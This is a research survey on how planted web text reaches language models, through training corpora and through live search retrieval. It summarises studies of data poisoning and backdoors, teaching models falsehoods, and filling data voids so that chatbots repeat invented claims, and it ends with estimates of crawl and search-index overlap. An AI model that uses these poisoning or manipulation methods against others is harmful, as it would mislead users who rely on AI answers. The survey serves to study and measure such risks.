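| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | Depends on the page |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | Close to 100% if it is in English |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | Depends on the page |

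The English filter removes so many pages because much of the web is in other languages. If English pages did as well on the other filters as the sampled pages, about 14% would pass all the filters (0.288 × 0.471). This is a rough guess, since the sampled pages all had comments and a careful author could study what passes the filters. Such study may not help much, because survival did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the added comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. However, those revisions changed only a comment, and a page's author can change the whole page.

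Whatever the right percentage is, it has to be multiplied by the probability that the crawler fetches the page, and the urn model does not provide that probability.

### Whether a model remembers what it trained on

A page in the corpus may have no effect that users notice. To test what planted text does, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company, using comparisons held back from training.

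A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained without the planted passages, favoured that side 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When planted passages made up 0.001% of the training text, the figure rose by 11.2 points to 63.7%. The researchers then gave the models instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor on example conversations to turn it into an assistant. After that, the planted text raised the figure by only 2.3 points. A hundred times as much planted text raised it by 19.0 points before instruction tuning and 2.6 after.

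These results are less alarming than the 0.001% figure suggests. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or something like ten thousand short passages. Instruction tuning also removed more of the effect in larger models than in small ones. When the passages had no question-and-answer labels, and so were more like ordinary web text, the effect in the largest model after tuning was −0.3 points even at the highest dose. The experiment also measured a preference between two car makers, which is a matter of opinion, so it does not show how a model would come to state a false fact.

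*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, though most of the backdoors made the model write gibberish. In the main experiment, each planted document contained a stretch of normal text, a trigger phrase and then random text. The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in the training data. The attack worked with 250 and 500 documents but failed with 100. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes it as a test of "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

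A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document contains a different continuation of it. The Ostrel's name is almost as rare, so a model might also learn a false claim about it from few documents. The experiment did not test that, and learning to produce noise after a phrase may be easier than learning that a frame is titanium.

For ordinary text, the size of the corpus does seem to affect how well a model memorizes a passage. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted invented biographies and other passages into a web corpus between 0 and 256 times each, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorized the passages less well. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could supply a missing detail almost every time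 when given most of the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

A shopper who asks about the Ostrel gives the model only a name, so the harder test applies. Commercial corpora are also far larger. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in their smaller corpus. If the number of copies had to grow in proportion, 16 copies would become 2,400. It may not have to, because larger models remember text after fewer repetitions, as Wei and colleagues found when they compared their two model sizes.

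The point in training at which a model is given a text also matters, and the publisher of a web page has no control over that. Smaller models given the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end, while those given it in the last quarter retained it best.

### How many repetitions recall takes

Several groups have counted how often a fact appears in a corpus and then tested whether a model trained on that corpus can answer questions about it correctly. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and gave them multiple-choice questions. The models scored between 79% and 89% on facts that appeared at least 1,024 times, and between 26% and 33% on rarer facts, where some answers must have been correct by chance. The counts are rough because the researchers counted a fact whenever its two names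 appeared in the same sentence.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. The amount learned rose sharply around a threshold share, below which the model learned almost none of the biographies. Longer training barely helped below the threshold, and a model with 70 million weights still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

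Their explanation is that a model has limited room. Training rewards it for predicting text correctly, so it gains most by storing whatever comes up most often, and a rare fact is not worth the space. A larger model has already stored the more common patterns and has room left for rarer ones. The theory predicts how the threshold frequency f falls as model size M grows:

f ∝ 1 / M^(b + 1)

Here b describes how quickly larger models improve at predicting web text in general. In the experiments the whole exponent was about 1.15, so doubling model size cut the required frequency by slightly more than half. Gu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often the web mentions a subject. They caution that the switch will look less sharp in real corpora, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

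Larger models show the same dependence on both size and frequency. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of the answers. Model size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in answer quality across 16 of the models, and between 74% and 94% within a single model family. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that frequency strongly predicts recall from early in training onwards. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that when a fact first appears in training may also affect recall. The number of copies of a claim therefore does not fully determine whether a model will remember it.

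### Teaching a model something false

Most of this research concerns true or invented facts that nothing else in the corpus contradicts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tried to replace facts that models had already learned, such as the capital of France. They further trained finished Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, varying the share of false statements.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that switched to the false version |
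|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 55% of answers flipped when 50–100% of the statements were false, but the detailed results show this only when at least 90% were false. The extra training used only statements about the tested facts. On the web, a false sentence is surrounded by billions of unrelated ones, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary corpus.

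The pattern is still useful because it suggests that the balance of true and false statements about a subject matters. Someone planting web pages could not supply close to 90% of the statements about the capital of France, but the Ostrel page could have that share for its own subject from the start, although it would lack repetition.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests how much repetition that might take. The researchers further trained models on documents written to support a false fact, and the models typically began to answer in line with it after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training repeatedly on a small set of documents worked well for plausible falsehoods, but variety mattered more for outrageous ones. Agreement with one outrageous falsehood fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones.

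Varied wording can also help a model remember harmless facts. When a biography was repeated many times in training, Wei and colleagues' larger model recalled details from a name alone better if the repetitions were paraphrases rather than identical copies. So sites that reword the Ostrel claim may do more to fix it in a model's memory than sites that paste it, and a developer's own rewriting stage might have the same effect.

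A falsehood that a model repeats reliably may not affect everything the model does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from a board of eight cities, and the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than after truthful training. Planted text therefore shows up most strongly when a model is asked a direct question with the search tool off, which is the test an engineer would naturally use to check a search result.

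If a new model answers "titanium" with its search tool off, it may have guessed. Otherwise, on this evidence, it more likely trained on many copies and rewordings of the claim than on the first page alone.

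## From a published page to a live search answer

A page that never enters a training corpus can still turn up in a chatbot's answers within days. It has to be in a search index, the chatbot has to run a search, the search has to return the page, and the model has to use it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, writes the chance that an answer cites a page as a product:

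P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved, search)

The vertical bar means "given". A search cannot return a page that its index lacks, so indexing counts towards the chance of retrieval.

### Getting into the index

A page can appear in Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode only if Google has indexed it and it is eligible for an ordinary search result with a snippet, the short extract under a link. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a site that admits OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot, must also make sure that its web host doesn't block the crawler's addresses, and even then the site isn't guaranteed a place in ChatGPT's results. ChatGPT also sometimes sends queries to outside search companies, which OpenAI says include Bing for business and university accounts.

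How quickly search engines and AI crawlers find a new page depends heavily on where it is published. Guerra and colleagues published 56 pages, each on a topic with almost no existing coverage. They put 20 on a website more than six years old that other sites already linked to, 21 on new sites whose pages they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. Google indexed the pages on the old site and the submitted pages within 48 hours. Crawlers associated with AI companies reached the old site ten days after launch (the researchers could not track such visits to the new sites).

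On day 25 they put three versions of a question about each topic to ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity. The table gives the share of the 504 answers that repeated the page's content or linked to it.

| Model | Old site | New site, submitted by hand | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

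The three kinds of site carried different topics, which may account for some of the gaps but are less likely to explain the zeros. Common Crawl also tends to miss new sites that nobody links to, so if its author did nothing to announce it, the Ostrel page would probably not appear in either training data or live search.

The answers had settled down by day 25, but a page can appear in them much sooner. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote on his personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he recalls that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours, too soon for it to have come from a training run.

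### Whether the model searches at all

If a model does not search, it answers from what it learned in training, and a new page cannot inform the answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

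Part of the difference comes from the instructions that developers put before a conversation. The researchers swapped OpenAI's instructions between models, using copies that other people had extracted and published. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched the web in response to 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and only 169 under o4-mini's, so most of the difference lies in the models themselves.

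The subject of a prompt also affects whether a search happens. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) found that ChatGPT searched the web for 18 of 23 commercial prompts and 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum works for a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, but the gap is very wide. Even the same question may trigger a search one time and not the next. In work by Schulte and colleagues that Martinez reviews, 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs involved no search.

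Amani and colleagues also scored the answers for quality. When search was optional, answers the models wrote from memory scored higher than those for which they searched, which suggests that models mostly search where their memory is weak. In everyday use, then, a model often has little in memory about the topic of a search. An engineer who asks every question twice, with search off and with search on, creates comparisons that would not come up in an ordinary conversation.

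### Turning a question into queries

A model rarely searches for the user's question as written. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a drug the user never mentioned. Google sends several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

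Rewriting gives a page several chances to be retrieved, but its author cannot know the exact queries in advance. A page that answers "What is the Ostrel's frame made of?" might not appear in the results if the model searches for "best lightweight travel umbrellas 2026".

### Chen and Koudas's replay

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed the process from query to citation. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, a monitoring platform they operate sent two fixed lists of questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The first list had 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands, and produced 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations. The second had 55 questions about proposal-writing software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market with many small vendors, and produced 14,850 answers with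 71,849 citations.

An answer shows which pages it cites but not which pages the model passed over. To see those, the researchers sent the questions again through ChatGPT's and Gemini's programming interfaces. They ran the 651 home internet questions 13 times on 11 days, ending on 7 October. ChatGPT's interface returns the search queries and a ranked list of the pages they found. Gemini's returns the queries and the sources used, but no ranking, and the researchers could not replay the questions on Perplexity, so the detailed results are about ChatGPT.

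ChatGPT split each question into about four short queries, which kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries. When researchers asked the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries shared 2.7% of their entries, and the two sets of cited pages shared 15%, so a single test can easily miss a page that other users see.

All 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited were in its own search results. On average, it consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. A link in an answer is therefore good evidence that the model retrieved the page, but no evidence about whether it also trained on it.

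ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first in its list, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. If ChatGPT searches in 42.2% of runs, the rate implied by Schulte and colleagues, and the Ostrel page always ranks first, the chance of a citation is 0.422 × 1 × 0.438, or about 18%. If the page always ranked 15th, the chance would be about 1.5%. These estimates are only rough illustrations, because the search and citation rates come from different studies that used different questions.

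A source's position can itself affect how a model uses it. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas supplied the same eight sources in every rotation of their order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's cited sources about equally often in every position. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on invented questions, changing only whether the page supporting the right answer or the one supporting a wrong answer came first. In nine of the models, putting the page supporting the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The effect mostly disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full instead of choosing which pages to open.

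### Why a Google rank is a poor guide

ChatGPT can retrieve a page that does not appear in Google's top results. When Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries through Google, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from the top 50 results. On Bing, 99% were missing from the top 30. However, 51% of the retrieved pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50, so ChatGPT was often using different pages from the same sites.

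Even though Gemini uses Google Search to find its sources, 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50 results. This seems to conflict with Google's statement that its AI answers use its core ranking systems. But the statement is about AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the replay tested a Gemini model through its API.

Blocking a crawler did not reliably keep a page out of live search answers. When the researchers checked, 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited had a robots.txt rule against OAI-SearchBot, and 19.9% of the pages Gemini cited had one against Googlebot. Some sites may have added the rule after the crawler visited, and ChatGPT may have found some pages through an outside search company.

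Much of the advice that companies sell on getting into AI answers also does poorly when tested. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, because popular sites use such blocks more. Relevance still predicted citations. Pages whose titles were one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between pages) closer to the questions people asked got 14.1% more citations, and pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer got 15.5% more. But all the measured properties of a page together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a site, while how often and how high the page appeared in ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%.

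Those results also change over time. Chen and Koudas compared two fortnights ten weeks apart and found that citation counts from one accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. A model's training text stays fixed, so what it learned may match today's search results but not next month's.

All these numbers come from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and from commercial questions in English about the US market. The questions were written for organisations that use the platform, and real users may ask different ones. The replay also took place after the 90 days had ended, and it used a programming interface, which may not behave like the phone app. The second market offers some reassurance because the main retrieval results held there too, with 99% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved absent from Google's top 50. Questions about news,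 medicine and simple facts remain untested.

### How memory steers retrieval

Chen and Koudas found signs that a model's memory and its live search interact well before the answer. They turned search off and asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend for every question, then compared its replies with what it did when it could search.

ChatGPT's model wrote a brand into its search queries in 67% of cases when it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and in 11% of cases when it had not. Websites that the model had named from memory ranked 1.38 times higher in its search results. At equal rank, they also had 1.60 times the odds of being cited, which would raise a page's chance of citation from 20% to about 29%. Of ChatGPT's citations, 47% went to websites that the model had named from memory. Some of this overlap reflects general popularity, because the share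 was still 25% when the researchers compared the citations with websites named for a different question.

Memory and a search result can therefore depend on each other even when no page is behind both. Suppose a new model learned from its training text that the Ostrel has a titanium frame. A shopper asks about the frame, and the model searches for "Ostrel titanium frame". The search ranks pages by closeness in meaning, so a recent review that mentions titanium comes above the manufacturer's page, which says steel. The review appeared after the training cutoff and its author copied nobody. Memory and search agree, but if the model had remembered steel, it would have searched for something else and might never have opened the review. In symbols:

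P(search finds "titanium" | memory says "titanium") > P(search finds "titanium" | memory says "steel")

The two sides would be equal if the sources were independent. Comparing the review with the training corpus would not reveal the dependence, because they have no pages in common. Using a fixed query that the model did not write would remove this influence from the search, but not from the model's choice among the results.

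The umbrella example goes further than the evidence. Chen and Koudas measured brands and websites in queries, not beliefs about what a product is made of. They also stress that their results are associations. Well-known brands are bigger, get more coverage and attract more links, and any of these could put a brand into both a model's memory and its search results, even if neither affects the other. Testing whether memory affects search would require changing a model's memory and seeing whether its searches change. But a common cause would also make memory and search dependent, so this alternative does little to make their agreement more trustworthy.

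Xiao and Yu tested for a related effect by giving models a wrong hypothesis at the start of a task, then letting them search a small collection of documents about invented people and events. The share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found any evidence against the hypothesis fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as badly, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed. Three other models, including GLM-5, found the contrary evidence as often as before but lost between 15 and 22 points of accuracy. The experiment shows that a model's starting hypothesis can determine what its search finds, and that some models are far more prone to this than others. It does not show that a remembered belief would have the same effect, because the hypothesis came from the user and the models had no memories of the invented material.

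A model can also answer from memory without relying on the pages it retrieves. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. The answer still came with links, and a reader would have to open them all to discover that part of it had no source. Chen and Koudas also tested the effect of brand names experimentally. They showed models product descriptions under different brand names and told them that the names were random and carried no information. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

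### Questions that few pages answer

The small software vendors in Chen and Koudas's second market had no such reputation. Without searching, ChatGPT's model named the vendors under study for only 2% to 16% of the questions. When it searched, it included brand names in 3% of its queries, compared with 28% for home internet, and picked up vendors' names from its first round of results instead. A model's answer follows the pages it finds more closely when the model has retained less about the subject from training. If an answer cited an outside page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named that vendor were 39.7 times as high, compared with 4.2 times for the big internet brands.

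A question that few or no sources cover is called a data void. Golebiewski and boyd described the idea for search engines in 2019, and Guerra and colleagues applied it to chatbots. Some voids arise naturally, such as in the hours after a sudden event, when people search before reporters have published anything. Others are created deliberately, when somebody invents a term, publishes the only page about it, and encourages people to look it up. Old terms that careful writers have dropped, unusual phrases for familiar ideas, and questions that assume a conspiracy theory is true can be used in the same way.

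A few pages can fill the results for such a question because a search engine ranks whatever it has. If a model consults 26 pages and fewer than 26 mention the Ostrel, any of those that the search engine has indexed is likely to make the list whatever its quality, and pages about other umbrellas take up the remaining places. Rewriting the query does not help much, since each new version returns the same few pages. It may even make the model more likely to cite them, because the odds of ChatGPT citing a page were 10.8 times as high when several of its searches had returned it.

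The pages that Guerra and colleagues published were all of this kind. One claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. When the researchers asked why so many small planes there were red, six of the nine answers cited the page and two more listed it as a source. Across all 504 answers, 31% cited, used or listed the planted page. Pages appeared most often when their claims were attached to recent events and least often for conspiracy questions. A sceptical tone in the question made little difference to whether the page appeared, but made a warning more likely. Of the answers that cited or used a page, 73% contained no warning about it.

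A data void can close quickly. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's record of searches for Germain's hot-dog topic was a flat line, so he had almost no competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that put herself first, the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. According to Scientific American, he suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. The first page to fill a void may therefore gain support from later pages that only discuss it, even those that debunk it. Audits of Russian propaganda in chatbot answers have also pointed to data voids as a cause.

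A page that fills a void in search can also end up in a training corpus. Guerra and colleagues took their pages down when the experiment ended, but their sites had been open to crawlers for at least 25 days, so an archive may still hold copies.

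## How large the overlap is between training crawls and search indexes

The size of the overlap between a training crawl and a search index depends on whether one counts pages, websites or claims, and on whether the overlap is given as a percentage of the crawl or of the index. It also depends on whether a page that searches return every day counts for more than one they never return.

Any figure for overlap needs two named collections, because servers create many pages on request and the web therefore has no fixed size. In the Common Crawl mailing list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer.

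### One overlap, many percentages

Let S be the set of pages in a search index and T the set of pages in a training crawl. Containment is the share of one collection that is also in the other, so it has a direction:

share of S in T = |S ∩ T| / |S|

share of T in S = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Here S ∩ T is the set of pages in both S and T, and the vertical bars mean "number of pages in". An engineer who finds a page through search and wonders whether the model also trained on it needs the share of S that is also in T.

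Jaccard similarity divides the shared pages by all the pages in either collection:

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard index, J, is the same whichever collection is compared with the other, and it is always low when the collections differ greatly in size. If collection S has 10 pages and collection T has 40, J cannot exceed 25%, even if T contains every page in S.

All these formulas treat a famous page and a forgotten one alike. A weighted share gives each page p a weight w(p), such as the number of times searches return it:

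weighted share of S in T = Σ w(p) over pages in both / Σ w(p) over pages in S

Suppose an archive holds 40 pages about umbrellas from 8 websites, and a search index holds 10 pages from 5 websites. The two collections share two pages and four websites. Another page in the index reprints an archived article at a different address, and three more make claims that the archive contains in other words. The two shared pages account for 70 of every 100 results that the search engine returns.

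| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the index's pages in the archive | 2/10 | 20% |
| Share of the archive's pages in the index | 2/40 | 5% |
| Jaccard similarity of pages | 2/48 | 4% |
| Share of the index's pages with the same page or a near-copy in the archive | 3/10 | 30% |
| Share of the index's pages whose claim is in the archive | 6/10 | 60% |
| Share of the index's websites in the archive | 4/5 | 80% |
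| Share of returned results in the archive | 70/100 | 70% |

The results range from 4% to 80%, and all are correct. The share of claims matters most for double counting but is the hardest to measure. In this example, someone who looked up web addresses in the archive would find two pages and miss the other four whose claims the archive contains.

### Sampling one engine and checking another

Search companies do not publish lists of the pages they index. In *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap* (1998), Bharat and Broder described a way to estimate the overlap between two search engines using only queries. To estimate the share of engine A's pages that engine B also had, they sent A a random query and picked a random page from the first 100 results. They then searched B for about eight of the page's most distinctive words. They repeated this thousands of times and used the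 fraction of pages that turned up on B as their estimate.

Running the test in both directions also gives the relative size of the two indexes, because both containments describe the same shared pages:

|A| × (share of A in B) = |B| × (share of B in A)

In Bharat and Broder's example, A has 4 pages, B has 12, and they share 2. Half of a sample from A is also in B, while a sixth of a sample from B is also in A, so B must be three times as large as A.

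The overlap between real search engines also depended heavily on whose pages were sampled. In November 1997, AltaVista had 50% of the pages sampled from Infoseek, while Infoseek had 15% of those sampled from AltaVista. Only 1.4% of the pages indexed by at least one of AltaVista, Infoseek, HotBot and Excite were in all four indexes.

The method tends to overestimate the overlap because it favours pages that are more likely than average to be in several indexes. Random queries tend to find long pages with many different words, and the limit of 100 results favours pages that the engine ranks highly. Bharat and Broder confirmed this bias in preliminary tests with direct access to AltaVista's index, where the overlap fell. Pages with more than one address cause the opposite error, because a strict comparison of addresses treats them as different pages.

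In *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages*, Gulli and Signorini (2005) repeated the exercise with Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask, and found overlaps of about 36% to 78% between pairs of indexes. They estimated that 29% of the pages indexed by at least one of the four engines were in all four. Indexes had grown far more alike in under eight years, so any such figure should be given with its date.

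A search can miss a relevant page even when the page is in the search engine's index. According to *Index size and estimation*, a Stanford NLP textbook chapter, search engines divide their indexes into tiers and do not consult every tier for every query. A page deep inside a website may appear only when someone restricts the search to that site.

### A search index compared with Common Crawl

*ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of a search index with a source of training text. It describes a research collection of 10 billion pages built from the index of a commercial search engine. The paper does not name the engine, but three of its five authors worked at Microsoft, which runs Bing.

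The search engine already had a model that used past clicks to predict how likely each page was to satisfy a searcher. The researchers used its scores to group pages by popularity. They drew 200 million pages from the most popular group, 1.8 billion from pages people regularly visit through search, and 8 billion from less-visited pages. They left out pages that searchers barely visit, along with spam, adult content and some sites about private individuals.

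They collected the sample around February 2022 and compared its addresses with those in two Common Crawl snapshots (single monthly crawls) from July and August 2022. The percentages below are based on the paper's counts of pages that Common Crawl fetched successfully.

| Pages sampled from the search index | Number of pages | In the July snapshot | In the August snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 200 million | 13.8% | 10.0% |
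| Regularly visited | 1.8 billion | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Less visited | 8 billion | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Whole sample | 10 billion | 4.4% | 3.0% |

In the other direction, the index sample contained 14.3% of the July snapshot's 3.1 billion pages and 11.4% of the August snapshot's 2.6 billion. The Jaccard similarities were 3.5% and 2.4%.

Domains overlapped far more than pages did. The July snapshot had at least one page from 42% of the domains in the index sample, and from 71% of the domains in the sample's most popular group. The index sample included 74% of the July snapshot's domains. The August figures were all within about one percentage point of these.

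Common Crawl's limits explain much of the gap between pages and domains. Since the summer of 2021, it has taken at most 25 million addresses from any domain and 150,000 from any host (one site name, such as en.wikipedia.org). Many large sites also limit how often crawlers may visit, and they have more reason to make an exception for a search engine that sends them readers. As a result, the 20 largest domains supply about 13% of the pages in the index sample but about 2.5% of the pages in each snapshot.

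A page can rank well on Google and still be missing from Common Crawl. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, attributes this partly to the default settings of the networks and firewalls that protect websites, some of which now block AI crawlers without telling the owner. Burns works for Common Crawl and does not say how many sites are affected.

Popular pages were more than three times as likely as less-visited ones to be in the July snapshot. The two collections are therefore not independent samples of the web, so multiplying their separate coverage rates would underestimate how much they share. Paris and colleagues trace this problem to early estimates of the web's size, which were too low because search engines tend to find the same pages.

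### How sampling affects each direction

The index sample affects the two containments differently. The researchers picked pages at random within each popularity group, so the share of the sample that is in Common Crawl is a fair estimate for the whole group. A larger sample would give much the same percentage. Including pages that searchers barely visit would probably lower it, since the rate falls from group to group as popularity drops.

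At least 14.3% of the July Common Crawl snapshot was in the search engine's index. The true share could be several times higher, because the comparison used only a sample of the index and counted any page outside that sample as missing.

Both figures are slightly low because the snapshots came five and six months after the index sample, and some pages disappeared in between. If pages disappeared at the rate Paris and colleagues found for German university sites, where 73% survive each year, 12% would have disappeared by July. Correcting for this would raise the July figure from 4.4% to about 5.1%.

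The use of only two snapshots matters far more, because developers often train on many. The July and August snapshots together must contain more of the index sample than either does alone. The paper does not give the combined figure, but its other counts set limits on it. Let x be the number of pages, in millions, that are in both snapshots and in the index sample. The two snapshots together then contain

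444.3 + 296.2 − x

million of the sampled pages. The snapshots had only 104.3 million pages in common, so x lies between 0 and 104.3. Together, they contained between 6.4% and 7.4% of the index sample.

### How much Common Crawl's snapshots share

Common Crawl's July and August snapshots had 104.3 million pages in common, which made up 3.4% of the July snapshot and 4.0% of the August one. The August snapshot had pages from 85% of July's domains, so Common Crawl was returning to most of the same websites but mostly fetching different pages.

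The two most popular groups of the search index sample contained more of Common Crawl's July snapshot than the August snapshot did. The two groups have 2 billion pages between them and contained 4.6% of the July snapshot. The August snapshot was larger, at 2.6 billion pages, but contained only 3.4%. Overwijk and colleagues describe their collection as covering a different part of the web from Common Crawl, which the domain figures support but these page figures don't.

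The low overlap between snapshots is partly deliberate. Common Crawl says it varies its sample over time to cover more of the web, while still returning often to popular pages. It publishes charts of the Jaccard similarity between snapshots, for both addresses and contents, and notes that the overlap in contents is about the same size as the 1% error in the estimate. The contents comparison uses digests, short codes computed from a page's exact contents, so a changed date or menu can make an old page look new.

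Combining many snapshots gives a much larger pool of pages. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of translated web pages, started with 68 snapshots going back to 2013, which held 169.4 billion documents. Removing repeated addresses left 29.6 billion, about 12 times the size of an average snapshot.

If 14.3% of the pages in such a pool were also in the index sample, as in the July snapshot, the pool would contain 4.2 billion of the 10 billion sampled pages, or 42%. This is probably too high, because many pages from the early snapshots had disappeared by 2022, and a page that Common Crawl fetched only once in seven years is probably less popular than one it fetched repeatedly. A pool that included every snapshot up to 2026 would be larger, so its share could exceed 42%.

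These measurements predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many reputable news sites have since blocked Common Crawl's crawler, so a new comparison might find less overlap for news. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Near-copies and reworded claims

Comparing addresses misses overlap when the same text appears at different addresses. Such duplication is common. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites earlier research in which about 30% of web pages were near-copies of others.

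*CopyCat* (2021) counted near-copies within and between large crawls. The software reduces each page to a 64-bit fingerprint, so that similar texts get similar fingerprints, and treats two pages as near-copies if their fingerprints differ by at most three bits. Between 14% and 52% of the pages within a crawl were near-copies, compared with about 0.7% to 2.5% between crawls.

The overlap figures between crawls are a poor guide to the overlap with a current search index. According to the project's code page, Webis' *chatnoir copycat*, the collections were ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12, two university crawls named after their years, and Common Crawl snapshots from 2015 and 2017. Most of these collections were made years apart, and none comes from a search engine.

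The high rate within crawls suggests how reprinting could raise the overlap. Suppose an article from the search index exists at five addresses, and each has a 4.4% chance of being in a given snapshot. If the chances are independent, the probability that the snapshot contains at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − 0.044)^5 ≈ 20%

The copies' chances of being in the training crawl are probably not independent, since copies often sit on similar kinds of site. Even so, a widely reprinted article is much more likely to be in the crawl than the copy at any one address.

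Fingerprints also miss many copies that a person would recognise. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) assembled 122,876 pairs of duplicate news articles, some with cuts or scanning errors. In the test set, 19% of the pairs shared no run of ten words. A paraphrase of the Ostrel article would be even harder to match.

No study appears to have measured how many claims a search index shares with a training corpus. A single average would not be very useful, because some claims are much more likely to be shared than others. Almost any large English corpus includes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while a claim published last week about an umbrella may be in none. For obscure claims that appear on only one page, the overlap is roughly the same as the overlap in pages.

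### Machine-written sites in both collections

Some research compares the kinds of material in training crawls and search indexes without matching individual pages. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites written mostly by language models. They took 15 pages from each site, scored each page with a detector of machine-written text, and classified the site by the distribution of its scores. On test sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones.

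Of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written. The share was 13.6% among sites in Bing's top 20 results for 10,000 how-to questions, which were taken from wikiHow article titles and submitted between February and August 2025.

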